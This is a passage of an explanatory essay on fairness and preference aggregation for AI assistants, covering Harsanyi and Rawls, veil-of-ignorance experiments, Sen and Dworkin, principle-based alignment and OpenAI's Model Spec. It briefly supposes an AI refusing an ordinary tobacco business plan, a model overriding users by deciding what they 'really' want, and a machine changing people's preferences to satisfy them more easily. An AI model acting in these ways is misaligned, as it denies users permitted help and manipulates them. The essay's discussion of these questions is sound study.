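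He was rejecting the independence axiom for the overall ranking. That axiom implies that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is just as good as either. Harsanyi replied that people should be at least as rational when deciding for others as when deciding for themselves, and he took the axioms to define what rationality requires.

A more conciliatory reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair coin toss is different from losing because the assistant always favours Ana. If Chloe minds the difference, her utilities already include it, and the coin toss then has a higher total utility without breaking any axiom. This reply works only if people care about being treated fairly. It also weakens the axiom, which rules out very little if every outcome can include how it came about.

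Diamond's view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose Ana wins the coin toss. The assistant can now do Ana's slides or toss again, and if tossing is better than picking Ana, it should toss again, and so on for ever. The natural answer, which seems right, is that Chloe has already had her chance. But this means the assistant must consider what happened earlier as well as what could happen next.

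A designer who prefers maximin has to decide whether to apply it to chances or to results. Applying it to results gives all three plans a score of 0, because one of the women always ends up with nothing. Applying it to chances gives the coin 5 and the other plans 0. It also keeps the assistant from doing two jobs badly when both women would rather toss a coin for one job done well, but it brings back Diamond's problem of endless tossing.

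A separate concern for fairness might be unnecessary if people's gains and losses evened out over time. Edgeworth argued that they will if a society maximises the total on every occasion, so each person can expect to do well from the policy. Rawls answers that this holds only when the decisions are small and largely independent, and when luck spreads their effects evenly. Abolishing a tariff on food, for example, may permanently favour factory workers over landowners. The morning summaries don't meet these conditions, because Ana and Ben outvote Chloe every day.

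### Two choices behind one veil

Harsanyi's imaginary chooser doesn't know which person she will be and has an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls calls this kind of ignorance a veil of ignorance. Of the three policies, she picks A, which has the highest average utility, 7.

Rawls thinks people behind the veil would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would then accept inequalities of income and power only if these benefit the worst-off. He calls this last requirement the difference principle, which applies maximin to society's main institutions.

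Rawls agrees that maximin is an unusual rule which doesn't suit most decisions. He thinks it makes sense when three things are true:

1. The chooser can't make reliable estimates of the probabilities.
2. She cares very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The alternatives could have results that she could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that people behind the veil of ignorance, who know nothing about what their society is like or their likely place in it, have little reason to gamble with their liberties or a decent standard of living. His principles guarantee them both, whereas a society that maximised utility might, under some conditions, deprive some people of their freedom.

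Rawls illustrates maximin with a choice among three decisions, each with three possible results depending on circumstances. In hundreds of dollars, the first yields −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Under maximin, one picks the third. Someone who considers the circumstances equally likely and compares the averages, which are about 4.3, 4.3 and 6.3, would pick it too. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives sensible advice only when it agrees, or nearly agrees, with maximising expected utility.

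Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid relying on probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if he loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if he has at least an even chance of winning. In the same way, someone who follows maximin acts as if she is almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, and nothing justifies such pessimism.

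Rawls replies that nothing behind the veil supports equal chances either, so assuming them is only an indirect way of assuming the principle of average utility. Harsanyi partly agrees, saying that his equal chances can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. But then the moral principle supports his conclusion, and the calculation of chances adds little. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) likewise argues that the two men disagree about moral ideals, not about the technicalities of decision theory. Harsanyi's veil represents an ideal of impersonality, whereas Rawls' represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality.

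Harsanyi and Rawls also differ on what it would be like to turn out to be someone else. Harsanyi's chooser takes on each person's tastes and aims along with their circumstances, and counts their satisfaction as her own. Rawls thinks this leaves her with no aims of her own to choose by. The people behind his veil know that they have deep commitments, perhaps to a religion, but don't know which ones. A woman who wants to protect her faith, whatever it is, won't be content to become a satisfied believer in something else. Rawls' argument for putting liberty first therefore relies more on this view of the person than on pessimism about probabilities.

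Harsanyi's version also has a technical gap. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, describes a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan who have to go to a match together. Someone behind the veil must judge whether it is worse to be the cricket enthusiast at a baseball game or the baseball fan at a cricket match. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out in 1968 that the theory gives no definite answer, because each fan's own choices between lotteries don't determine the size of his unit of utility. Hammond adds that suitably rescaling people's utilities could turn any one person into a dictator.

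Hammond's solution is to let the chooser decide between different probabilities of becoming each person. The rate at which she would exchange a chance of being one fan for a chance of being the other puts their utilities on a common scale. This works for one chooser, but another might exchange those chances at a different rate.

How much Harsanyi's and Rawls's approaches differ in practice also depends on how cautious the chooser is. Suppose the numbers for the three policies are incomes, and she values an income of *y* at −1/*y*², so that avoiding a very low income matters far more to her than gaining a high one. The policies score −1.02, −0.12 and about −0.14, so by Harsanyi's method she chooses B, the same choice as under maximin. Rawls accepts that enough caution could bring average utility very close to the difference principle.

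### Tiny gains and large losses

Harsanyi's most damaging objection to maximin is that it gives the worst-off absolute priority, no matter how little they gain or how much everyone else loses. He begins with a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane could crash, maximin rules out the Chicago job, however small the risk.

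That example is about personal risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he defends the standard without relying on the rule. But Harsanyi also has examples about distribution. In one, two patients have severe pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, because he is worse off. It would also require funding an extremely expensive treatment that slightly helped one severely disabled person, even if many others had to give up higher education they badly wanted.

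Rawls had raised a similar problem himself. Under the difference principle, the justice of giving the rich another billion dollars could seemingly depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answered that such choices don't arise in real societies, because with equal liberty, open opportunities and competition, large gains for the rich usually come with gains for the poorest. In 1974 he added that maximin applies to a society's basic institutions and not to small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

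Harsanyi calls this defence inept. A health service that divides its budget between hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice as the doctor, and he asks how many people it takes before morality changes. He is right that the number of people alone can't matter. Rawls would do better to say that basic institutions are special because they shape people's lives from birth and nobody can easily leave them. But that would give little reason to use maximin in an office assistant, since Chloe can read her own mail instead of relying on it. The argument would apply better to an AI system that controlled access to jobs or housing.

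The softer rules largely avoid the extreme results in Harsanyi's examples. Suppose the assistant could raise Chloe from 3 to 3.01 by cutting Ana from 9 and Ben from 8 to 3.01 as well. This change is an improvement under maximin but not under the softer rules, since the square-root score falls from 7.56 to about 5.2 and the Nash product from 216 to about 27. The Nash product is extreme in a different way, because it is zero for any option that leaves one person at zero. It therefore ranks 1, 1 and 1 above 100, 100 and 0.

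These alternatives show that rejecting maximin doesn't commit anyone to maximising the sum. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. It finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but credits Rawls with showing that the sum is only one of many functions we might be morally required to maximise. Harsanyi himself accepts maximin as a useful approximation in work on taxation, because it doesn't require detailed comparisons between people. A machine that could identify who was worst off, but not how much anyone would gain, might use it for the same reason.

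### What people choose for an AI assistant

Besides arguing about what people would choose behind the veil, researchers can ask them. For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four in which everyone harvested trees from their own field. Some fields had many more trees than others, and larger harvests earned larger bonuses. The other three members were bots, although participants in four of the studies thought they were people. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when adding to some of the harvests. It could collect as many trees as possible by helping the members whose fields had the most trees, or it could help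 the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they define it as maximising the smallest harvest, which is maximin.

The researchers randomly assigned people to choose either before or after they learned which field they had.

| Study | Design | Recruited | Analysed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 776 | 2.6 |
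| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | 196 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. A ratio of 2.6 would raise an even chance of choosing that principle to about 72%. The two larger studies give the best estimates of the effect's size, because the first study's ratio of 9.3 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 2.7 to 37.6.

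After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. For some, the old choice would now mean a smaller bonus. Among those in study 2 who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of the veiled group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of the veiled group and 33% of the others kept to it when it no longer suited them. This round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to a principle.

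Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In study 1, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off would naturally describe that choice as fair, whatever the reason for it. In study 4 there were no other people to be fair to, yet the veil still made participants more likely to choose the same principle. Caution for their own sake could explain this, although a questionnaire about risk again predicted few of the choices.

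The veil's effect also seems to depend on wording. Participants in study 5 saw the same charts of who would get what, but without the phrase "most disadvantaged" the veil had no significant effect on their choices. The studies also offered only two principles, so they can't show whether people favour maximin or just want to give the worst-off some extra weight, as the square-root rule does. The harvest bonus was at most £1.50, so participants faced nothing like the intolerable outcomes Rawls had in mind.

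The veil of ignorance doesn't always lead people to favour the worst-off. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that it made people more willing to save the greater number in medical and traffic dilemmas. They asked people to imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected, which is Harsanyi's assumption.

When people have more options, many choose a compromise. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five students in Poland, Canada and the United States had to agree on a rule for distributing income without knowing which income class they would fall into. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average while either guaranteeing a minimum or limiting inequality. Of 34 groups, 23 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. In the office, the same kind of rule would lead to policy C with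 a minimum of 3 points and policy B with a minimum of 5, so people would still have to agree on the minimum.

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents converged even more strongly on the same compromise, which 29 of 33 groups chose. Three AI groups failed to agree, compared with seven human groups. The agents' choices varied with whether the model was American or Chinese and whether the instructions were in English, Mandarin or Spanish. This makes them poor evidence of what people want. It also suggests that developers who let AI agents negotiate a fair rule would partly determine the rule by choosing the model.

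### Fair shares of what?

All four rules start from people's utilities and differ only in how they combine them. Sen and Williams call this starting point welfarism, the view that only people's welfare, or the satisfaction of their preferences, matters when we judge an outcome. They point out that economists often apply Rawls' difference principle to utilities. Rawls applied it to primary goods, which are things people need whatever their aims, such as income and opportunities.

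The choice matters for the 11 spare hours. Maximin gave Ana 10 of them because each hour was worth only a tenth as much to her as to Ben. It would give her the same 10 hours whether she is blind and the assistant needs extra time to describe every chart, or she insists on having all her letters in rhyming verse.

In 1981, Ronald Dworkin made expensive tastes a central objection to equalising welfare. People with a taste for champagne need more money than beer drinkers to be equally satisfied, so a society that equalised satisfaction would have to give them more. This seems unfair to the beer drinkers, especially if the champagne drinkers cultivated their taste on purpose. Dworkin proposed equalising resources instead. He imagined shipwrecked people who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on their island. The auction ends when nobody would rather have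 someone else's bundle. Anyone who wants champagne can bid for it, but then has fewer shells left for other things.

An equal number of shells would not be enough for someone with a serious disability. Dworkin therefore added an imaginary insurance market, in which people decide how much cover to buy without knowing their own risk of becoming disabled. People who are disabled then receive the amount of cover the average person would have bought.

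Richard Arneson objected in 1989 that people don't choose all their expensive tastes. Someone may have grown up with them, or may find that the cheap alternatives make her miserable. Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare, which means giving people equally good prospects of satisfying their preferences and then holding them responsible for how they use them. On this view, Ana gets no extra hours if she took up verse last week, but she may get some if she can't help needing it. That seems fairer, but it requires the assistant to judge how far Ana is responsible for her tastes, and for that it would need to know much more about her than what she prefers.

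Amartya Sen gave a different answer in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. He considers a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as someone who takes great pleasure in everything. A utilitarian would give the disabled person less money, although he is already worse off. Maximin would give him more, but only as long as he is unhappy. If he has a cheerful temperament, a rule based on utility gives no reason to help him. A rule based on equal primary goods gives no reason either, since he has the same income as everyone else, even though he needs more of it to get around.

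Sen concludes that we should consider people's "basic capabilities", such as their ability to move around, feed themselves and take part in the life of their community. These capabilities also matter when people have learned to want very little. Sen and Williams note that someone under a brutal regime may not dare to desire freedom, and that a fair deal can be important to a person who doesn't specifically want one.

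Each of these standards would require an AI system to measure something different. Equal resources are the easiest to measure, because a developer can count the minutes or computing power each user receives. Equal capabilities would justify spending more time describing charts for Ana if she is blind, but not writing verse for her. Her ratings wouldn't show which she needs, because she could be equally dissatisfied in either case. The system would have to find out why an hour helps her so little.

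Sen's approach also needs a list of the capabilities that count, and Sen has always preferred to leave that list to public discussion. A developer who wrote the list alone would impose one view of a good life on millions of users, which is what Harsanyi wanted to avoid.

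## The case for principles instead of preferences

If preferences are filtered or added up differently, an AI system is still meant to satisfy preferences. Gabriel, Tan and others think these changes are not enough, because preferences are only evidence of what matters. A doctor who wants to make a patient well asks where it hurts to help her find the problem, but if a scan shows the problem is somewhere else, she treats it there. On this view, an AI system should likewise treat what people choose and say as evidence, and its designers have to decide what it should aim at.

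### Interests instead of wants

The most obvious candidate is what is good for people. According to Gabriel, most accounts of well-being include health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. An AI system that promoted these wouldn't help Ana to harm herself, however much she wanted to. If it looked after everyone's interests, it would also be less likely to help one person hurt another. It would also better serve people with adaptive preferences, which are preferences they have lowered to fit poor or unjust circumstances. For example, a worker who has stopped hoping for a safe factory still has an interest in one.

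Gabriel says researchers can study people's interests, though these may seem harder to measure than preferences, by collecting data about what people believe makes their lives go well and about what actually does. He also thinks people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want. Most accept that well-being has some core elements, and measures based on capabilities, like those Sen proposed, have won some support across cultures. Gabriel therefore suggests, as a rough limit, that acceptable AI shouldn't act against human interests.

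Considering people's interests doesn't determine what to do when those interests conflict. Punishing an innocent man to prevent a riot could be in the interest of society as a whole, but Gabriel thinks it would be wrong for a government or a machine to do it. Interests also leave open who counts, such as animals or people not yet born. They may leave out things that matter without being good for anyone in particular, such as a wilderness. A designer needs principles to settle these questions.

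### Principles that people accept for different reasons

A principle can combine the other targets on Gabriel's list. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A machine that followed it would usually do what its user wanted, within limits set by other people's interests. Principles can also take account of how well off people are compared with one another, what they have chosen, and which acts are wrong regardless of their total benefit.

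Gabriel asks which principles people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree about morality, instead of looking for the true moral theory to build into the machine. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory is the whole truth, since each of the main Western ones either gives answers that seem badly wrong in some cases or gives no clear answer. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument wouldn't convince everybody. Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one morality into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on everyone who rejects it, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination.

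People can share a principle without sharing the reasons for it. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he thinks rights reduce suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel finds human rights a promising basis for one, since they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the most widely supported rights are rights not to be harmed, and they give a machine very little guidance when harm isn't at stake, such as when it decides how long Chloe's summary should be. Rights to food, housing or health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

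Codes of AI ethics also agree less than they seem to. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and whom they applied to. For example, two companies could both promise fairness, one meaning that its software will be unbiased and the other that poor countries will share in the profits. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

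Gabriel has two other suggestions for finding fair principles. People could ask what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, as the participants in the harvesting game did on a small scale. He expects they would want AI to be safe, to remain open to human control, and not to leave large gaps between those who benefit and those who lose. Alternatively, people could debate the basic rules and vote on them. A vote gives the rules a legitimacy that a thought experiment can't, because people have actually endorsed them, but it could also entrench their mistakes. Earlier generations accepted serious injustices, so Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

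### How values produce preferences

Tan and colleagues arrive at a similar position by asking what a preference is. They divide the preferentist approach into four theses:

1. Human behaviour is roughly an attempt to satisfy preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and people should design and judge AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
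4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their preferences taken together.

They reject all four as general truths, though they think learning a single score from people's preferences works well enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip. Their main complaint is that preferences come at the end of a process. People first judge their options by several separate values, then weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can, and then decide.

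Sometimes people cannot weigh one value against another, as with the pyramids and the panda. A woman may know exactly how two countries compare on political freedom and material security and still be unable to say which would be better to live in.

A preference without the reasons behind it is also a poor guide to new situations. Ana skips the detailed summary on most mornings. If she does this to save time, she would want to hear about the lease, since moving offices at short notice would take weeks. If she does it because she trusts Ben to deal with the letters, she would want to know as soon as he resigns. Her choices are the same in both cases, so a machine would have to know her reasons to predict what she would want next.

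Someone who favours preference satisfaction can accept all this. Russell's machine is already uncertain about what people want, and a model of their reasons would help it infer this more accurately. This part of the argument shows that machines need richer evidence, but it does not show that preferences are the wrong target.

Changing values are a harder problem for preference satisfaction. People's aims change as they grow up, take up an art or adapt to an oppressive household, and the new aims needn't be better informed than the old ones. More information therefore can't determine which aims a machine should serve. If a machine always served people's current aims, changing what they want might also be easier than giving them what they want. To prevent this, a designer has to decide which ways of changing people are legitimate, and can't rely on their preferences to decide because the machine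 might change those preferences.

### The standards of a role

Tan and colleagues agree with Gabriel that the alignment target should be moral, but they think "what it morally ought to do" is too abstract to implement. They propose that each AI system meet the standards of its role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means behaving as a good assistant would.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It pays attention to the values behind her requests and lets those values develop without steering them. It also respects other people. If an angry user wants revenge, it may try to talk him out of it, and if he asks for help hurting someone, it may refuse.

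Appealing to the assistant's role works well for the lapsing lease. Anyone who summarises mail for a living knows to mention a letter with a legal deadline, regardless of what the reader usually skips, so the assistant can include the notice without working out what an ideally informed Ana would want. The role is less helpful when Ana wants three lines and Chloe wants three pages, because a good assistant would want to please both.

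Tan and colleagues argue that developers already train models on the standards of a role, though they describe this as training on preferences. The people who rate answers for RLHF usually follow instructions to judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting which one they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are judgements about whether an answer meets a standard, so a rule that makes sense for adding up enjoyment may not make sense for combining these judgements.

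Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but they don't show that the model ought to write the stories. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. One justification they offer comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds roughly that people should act only on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Another is that everyone might prefer a veto once they understood its costs and benefits.

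A preference utilitarian would answer that the developer asked the wrong people, since authors have preferences too. This is partly right. If 1,000 readers each gain 1 point and 20 authors each lose 60, the total falls by 200, so adding up everyone's preferences also protects the authors. With only 10 authors, the total rises by 400, and the model writes the stories. The veto would protect the authors in both cases. People who think authors own their work, however few authors there are, will see this as the reason for having rights.

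Their other example is harmful content. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, or see nothing wrong with a sexually demeaning picture, they will label it harmless, and a model trained on their labels will keep producing such content. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the groups it hurts. When people disagree sharply, a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

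Choosing affected raters is easy to defend because they often know more about the harm, and we already ask electricians about wiring without thinking it unfair to everyone else. Giving all the weight to the strongest objection is a kind of maximin and has the same fault, since one person with an unusual grievance could make a subject unavailable to millions of people. Tan and colleagues treat these rules as tools that a developer should judge by their results, not as definitions of what is right.

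The people affected would negotiate the standards, which would differ between systems. Tan and colleagues prefer this to one powerful AI that satisfies the preferences of humanity as a whole. They doubt that any machine could compute what would best satisfy everyone. They also doubt that anyone able to build an impartial machine would do so, because AI companies have to raise money and obey their governments. Whoever did build one would also hold enormous power.

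Powerful people usually get more out of negotiation. If employers and job applicants had to agree on what a good hiring assistant does, the employers could wait longer for a deal. Some roles are also harmful to begin with. For example, an assistant could meet every standard of the debt-collection trade and still make people miserable.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in December 2025, addresses this last problem. An AI system that does exactly what its company intends can still do damage if the company's aims conflict with everyone else's, so Edelman and colleagues want to align institutions and AI systems together. They think utility functions and preference rankings describe values too thinly for this, and that loose instructions such as "be fair" are no better because a model can interpret them in many ways. They propose "thick models of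 value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing wants, account for how people's choices depend on one another, and support reasoning about new cases.

Suppose Ben opens a messaging app forty times a day. A record of his choices shows that he likes the app. A thick model might show that he values his friends and opens it because he is afraid of losing touch. A system could then help him arrange a dinner with them. *Full-Stack Alignment* is mostly a research agenda, so we don't yet know whether machines can learn such descriptions reliably for millions of people.

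### Claims instead of wishes

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling examine two standards that developers often use, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", and find both incomplete. If a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, "helpful" doesn't determine which of the two the system should help. They also object that neither standard has a justification that the people affected could be expected to accept. In their view, an AI system is aligned when it follows principles produced by a fair process, and so treats everyone's claims fairly.

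A claim, unlike a preference, needs a reason that other people can recognise. This helps when a preference might be malicious. An assistant that filters out antisocial preferences has to work out whether Ben objects to Chloe's bonus from envy or from a sense of justice. An assistant that weighs claims can ask whether the bonus broke a rule that Ben is entitled to rely on, whatever his motive, though someone still has to decide what he is entitled to.

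*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers whether rules could settle how far each party's claims extend, but notes that this raises the question of who chooses the rules. It favours fair public deliberation whose results people actively endorse. It also expresses hope that fairer and more participatory methods will appear, which implies that they don't fully exist yet.

### Who picks the principles?

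If developers choose the principles, they impose their own values. If the public chooses instead, people's views about principles look a lot like preferences, and someone has to combine them. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of principles just as it does to rankings of summaries. Gabriel concedes that the paradoxes of social choice may arise here too.

The objection that principles are themselves preferences is partly correct, but people asked for a principle are answering a different question from people asked what they want. A football fan wants her team to win, but she can also see that a rule awarding it an extra goal would be a bad one. She can give reasons for a rule, other people can challenge them, and she has to accept the rule when it goes against her. Her view of the rule is still a preference, but a fairly impartial one, close to what Harsanyi called a moral preference. Supporters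 of principles therefore rely on preferences about rules, which people form in conditions meant to make them think about others.

People's preferences also affect how they apply principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate AI answers to judges, because they have to interpret vague principles and decide which should prevail when two conflict. Two raters with the same list of principles may favour different answers if one puts a patient's peace of mind first and the other puts something else first. The paper argues that current methods leave raters too much of this discretion and that hardly anyone examines how they use it. A company could therefore cite an admirable list of principles that had little effect on its model.

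Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models. Razeghi adds that many of the judgements made in these cases become visible only in the answers a model gives once people are using it, so an audit based on other text can miss them. A written list of principles is easier for outsiders to criticise than a reward model, but it gives them only part of the information they would need.

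### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project announced Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that let the public write the principles. It builds on Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's adult population, used a website called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

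Polis sorts people into groups who vote alike, and the organisers looked for statements with support in every group. A statement's score is roughly the product of the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If 60% of each group agree, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although the same number of people support it. This is the Nash product again, with groups in place of individuals. The organisers had replaced preferences about answers with preferences about principles, but they still needed a rule for combining them.

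The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious subjects, where a model might refuse to answer, it tended to recast the question in a positive way.

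Public input therefore changed the model without measurably reducing its abilities. The organisers still made many of the decisions. They recruited only Americans, wrote the first statements, removed some that participants submitted, merged others, and rewrote the results into a form suitable for training.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, describes moral graph elicitation, a method intended to avoid counting opinions. They tried it with 500 Americans on three divisive questions. In one, a girl asks an AI system for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant, starting with what the system should tell her and moving to what the participant thought worth paying attention to in such a decision. Two people who disagree about abortion may both want her to talk to someone who has faced the same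 choice.

Participants then compared pairs of these values and judged whether a person who moved from one to the other would become wiser. Their judgements connect the values in a network, the moral graph, and the system would act on the values that most connections lead to. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had looked for advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts.

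That is an encouraging answer to the problem of raters who don't recognise an antisemitic trope, because it suggests that a majority will sometimes defer to people who know more. But the graph is still a tally of people's judgements about wisdom. The chatbot's training may also have influenced how it worded people's values. The experiment ended with the graph, so it can't show how a model trained on the result would behave.

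OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, from preferences to principles. The company's public Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked answers to questions where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

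OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read the explanations of millions of people.

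OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The review considered risks, such as mass political persuasion, that participants had no reason to think about because they were judging single answers. This is a sensible reason not to copy their rankings straight into the rules. But OpenAI never asked participants whether they agreed with the final proposals. It also says it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, so the public had more influence over the less important rules. The immediate result was a set of edits to the Spec rather than a measured change in a model.

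Researchers are now trying to capture the reasons behind people's rankings. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, is about learning principles from people's reasons and values. Such principles would be more useful to a developer than rankings alone, but the developer would still decide whom to ask and what to do when people's reasons conflict.

### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI regards faithfulness as the foundation and describes it as understanding what matters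 to people and helping them pursue it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

The Spec is made up of principles, but most of them govern how much weight a model should give to what people want. OpenAI's earlier post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the levels, which the October revision largely keeps.

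| Kind of rule | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing a user or developer asks for | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| Stronger default | An explicit request | Approaching questions objectively |
| Guideline | Signs of what the user would like | Tone |

A model may adjust the tone of an answer to suit a user's revealed preferences, but it should depart from objectivity only in response to a stated preference. A user may ask for a one-sided argument, but the model shouldn't slant its answers because it predicts that the user would enjoy them more. No preference overrides a hard rule. This is close to Gabriel's idea that principles should determine when people's wishes have priority.

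The revised Spec also takes a position on informed preferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rejects two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations its users didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to send an angry email that he may regret. The assistant can point this out and help him reconsider, but it shouldn't act as if he has already made the decision it predicts he will eventually make.

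Except where a hard rule applies, a model that follows the Spec should behave much like Yudkowsky's genie, which warned Fred about his dangerous wish and then granted it. This seems right for an angry email, but it means the model would also grant a dangerous wish unless OpenAI thought of the danger when it wrote the hard rules.

Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in a difficult case. This is the problem Razeghi describes, and it occurs in one of the most detailed sets of principles any company has published. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

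### The reply from the preference side

Harsanyi's followers can argue that a principle serves either what people want or what its writers want for them. There is some evidence for this so far. Companies wrote more codes of AI ethics than anyone else. OpenAI says that dozens of people have written parts of its Model Spec and that anyone at the company can propose changes, but that a group of its staff approves the final text. Most people who use its models had no part in this process.

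OpenAI makes a related argument. It wants to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If they obeyed only the instructions that seemed good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. So when a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. A model that strictly followed people's interests might well refuse, since tobacco kills people.

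Principles that ignore preferences can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose an author would let a model imitate one of her stories for $5, and a reader would pay $8 for the imitation. A flat ban on imitating copyrighted work prevents a deal that both of them want. The veto that Tan and colleagues suggest leaves room for their preferences, because the author can waive it.

Supporters of principles, when accused of imposing values, can fairly reply that adding up preferences imposes values too. Someone has to decide whose preferences count, which ones to filter out, and how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Many people also object to adding up preferences at all, including followers of Rawls and religious believers who think some acts are wrong whatever the total. Gabriel adds that the technology isn't neutral either. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much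 reward as it can over time, which resembles utilitarianism, so it may be easier to build a machine that maximises a total than one that reliably respects rights.

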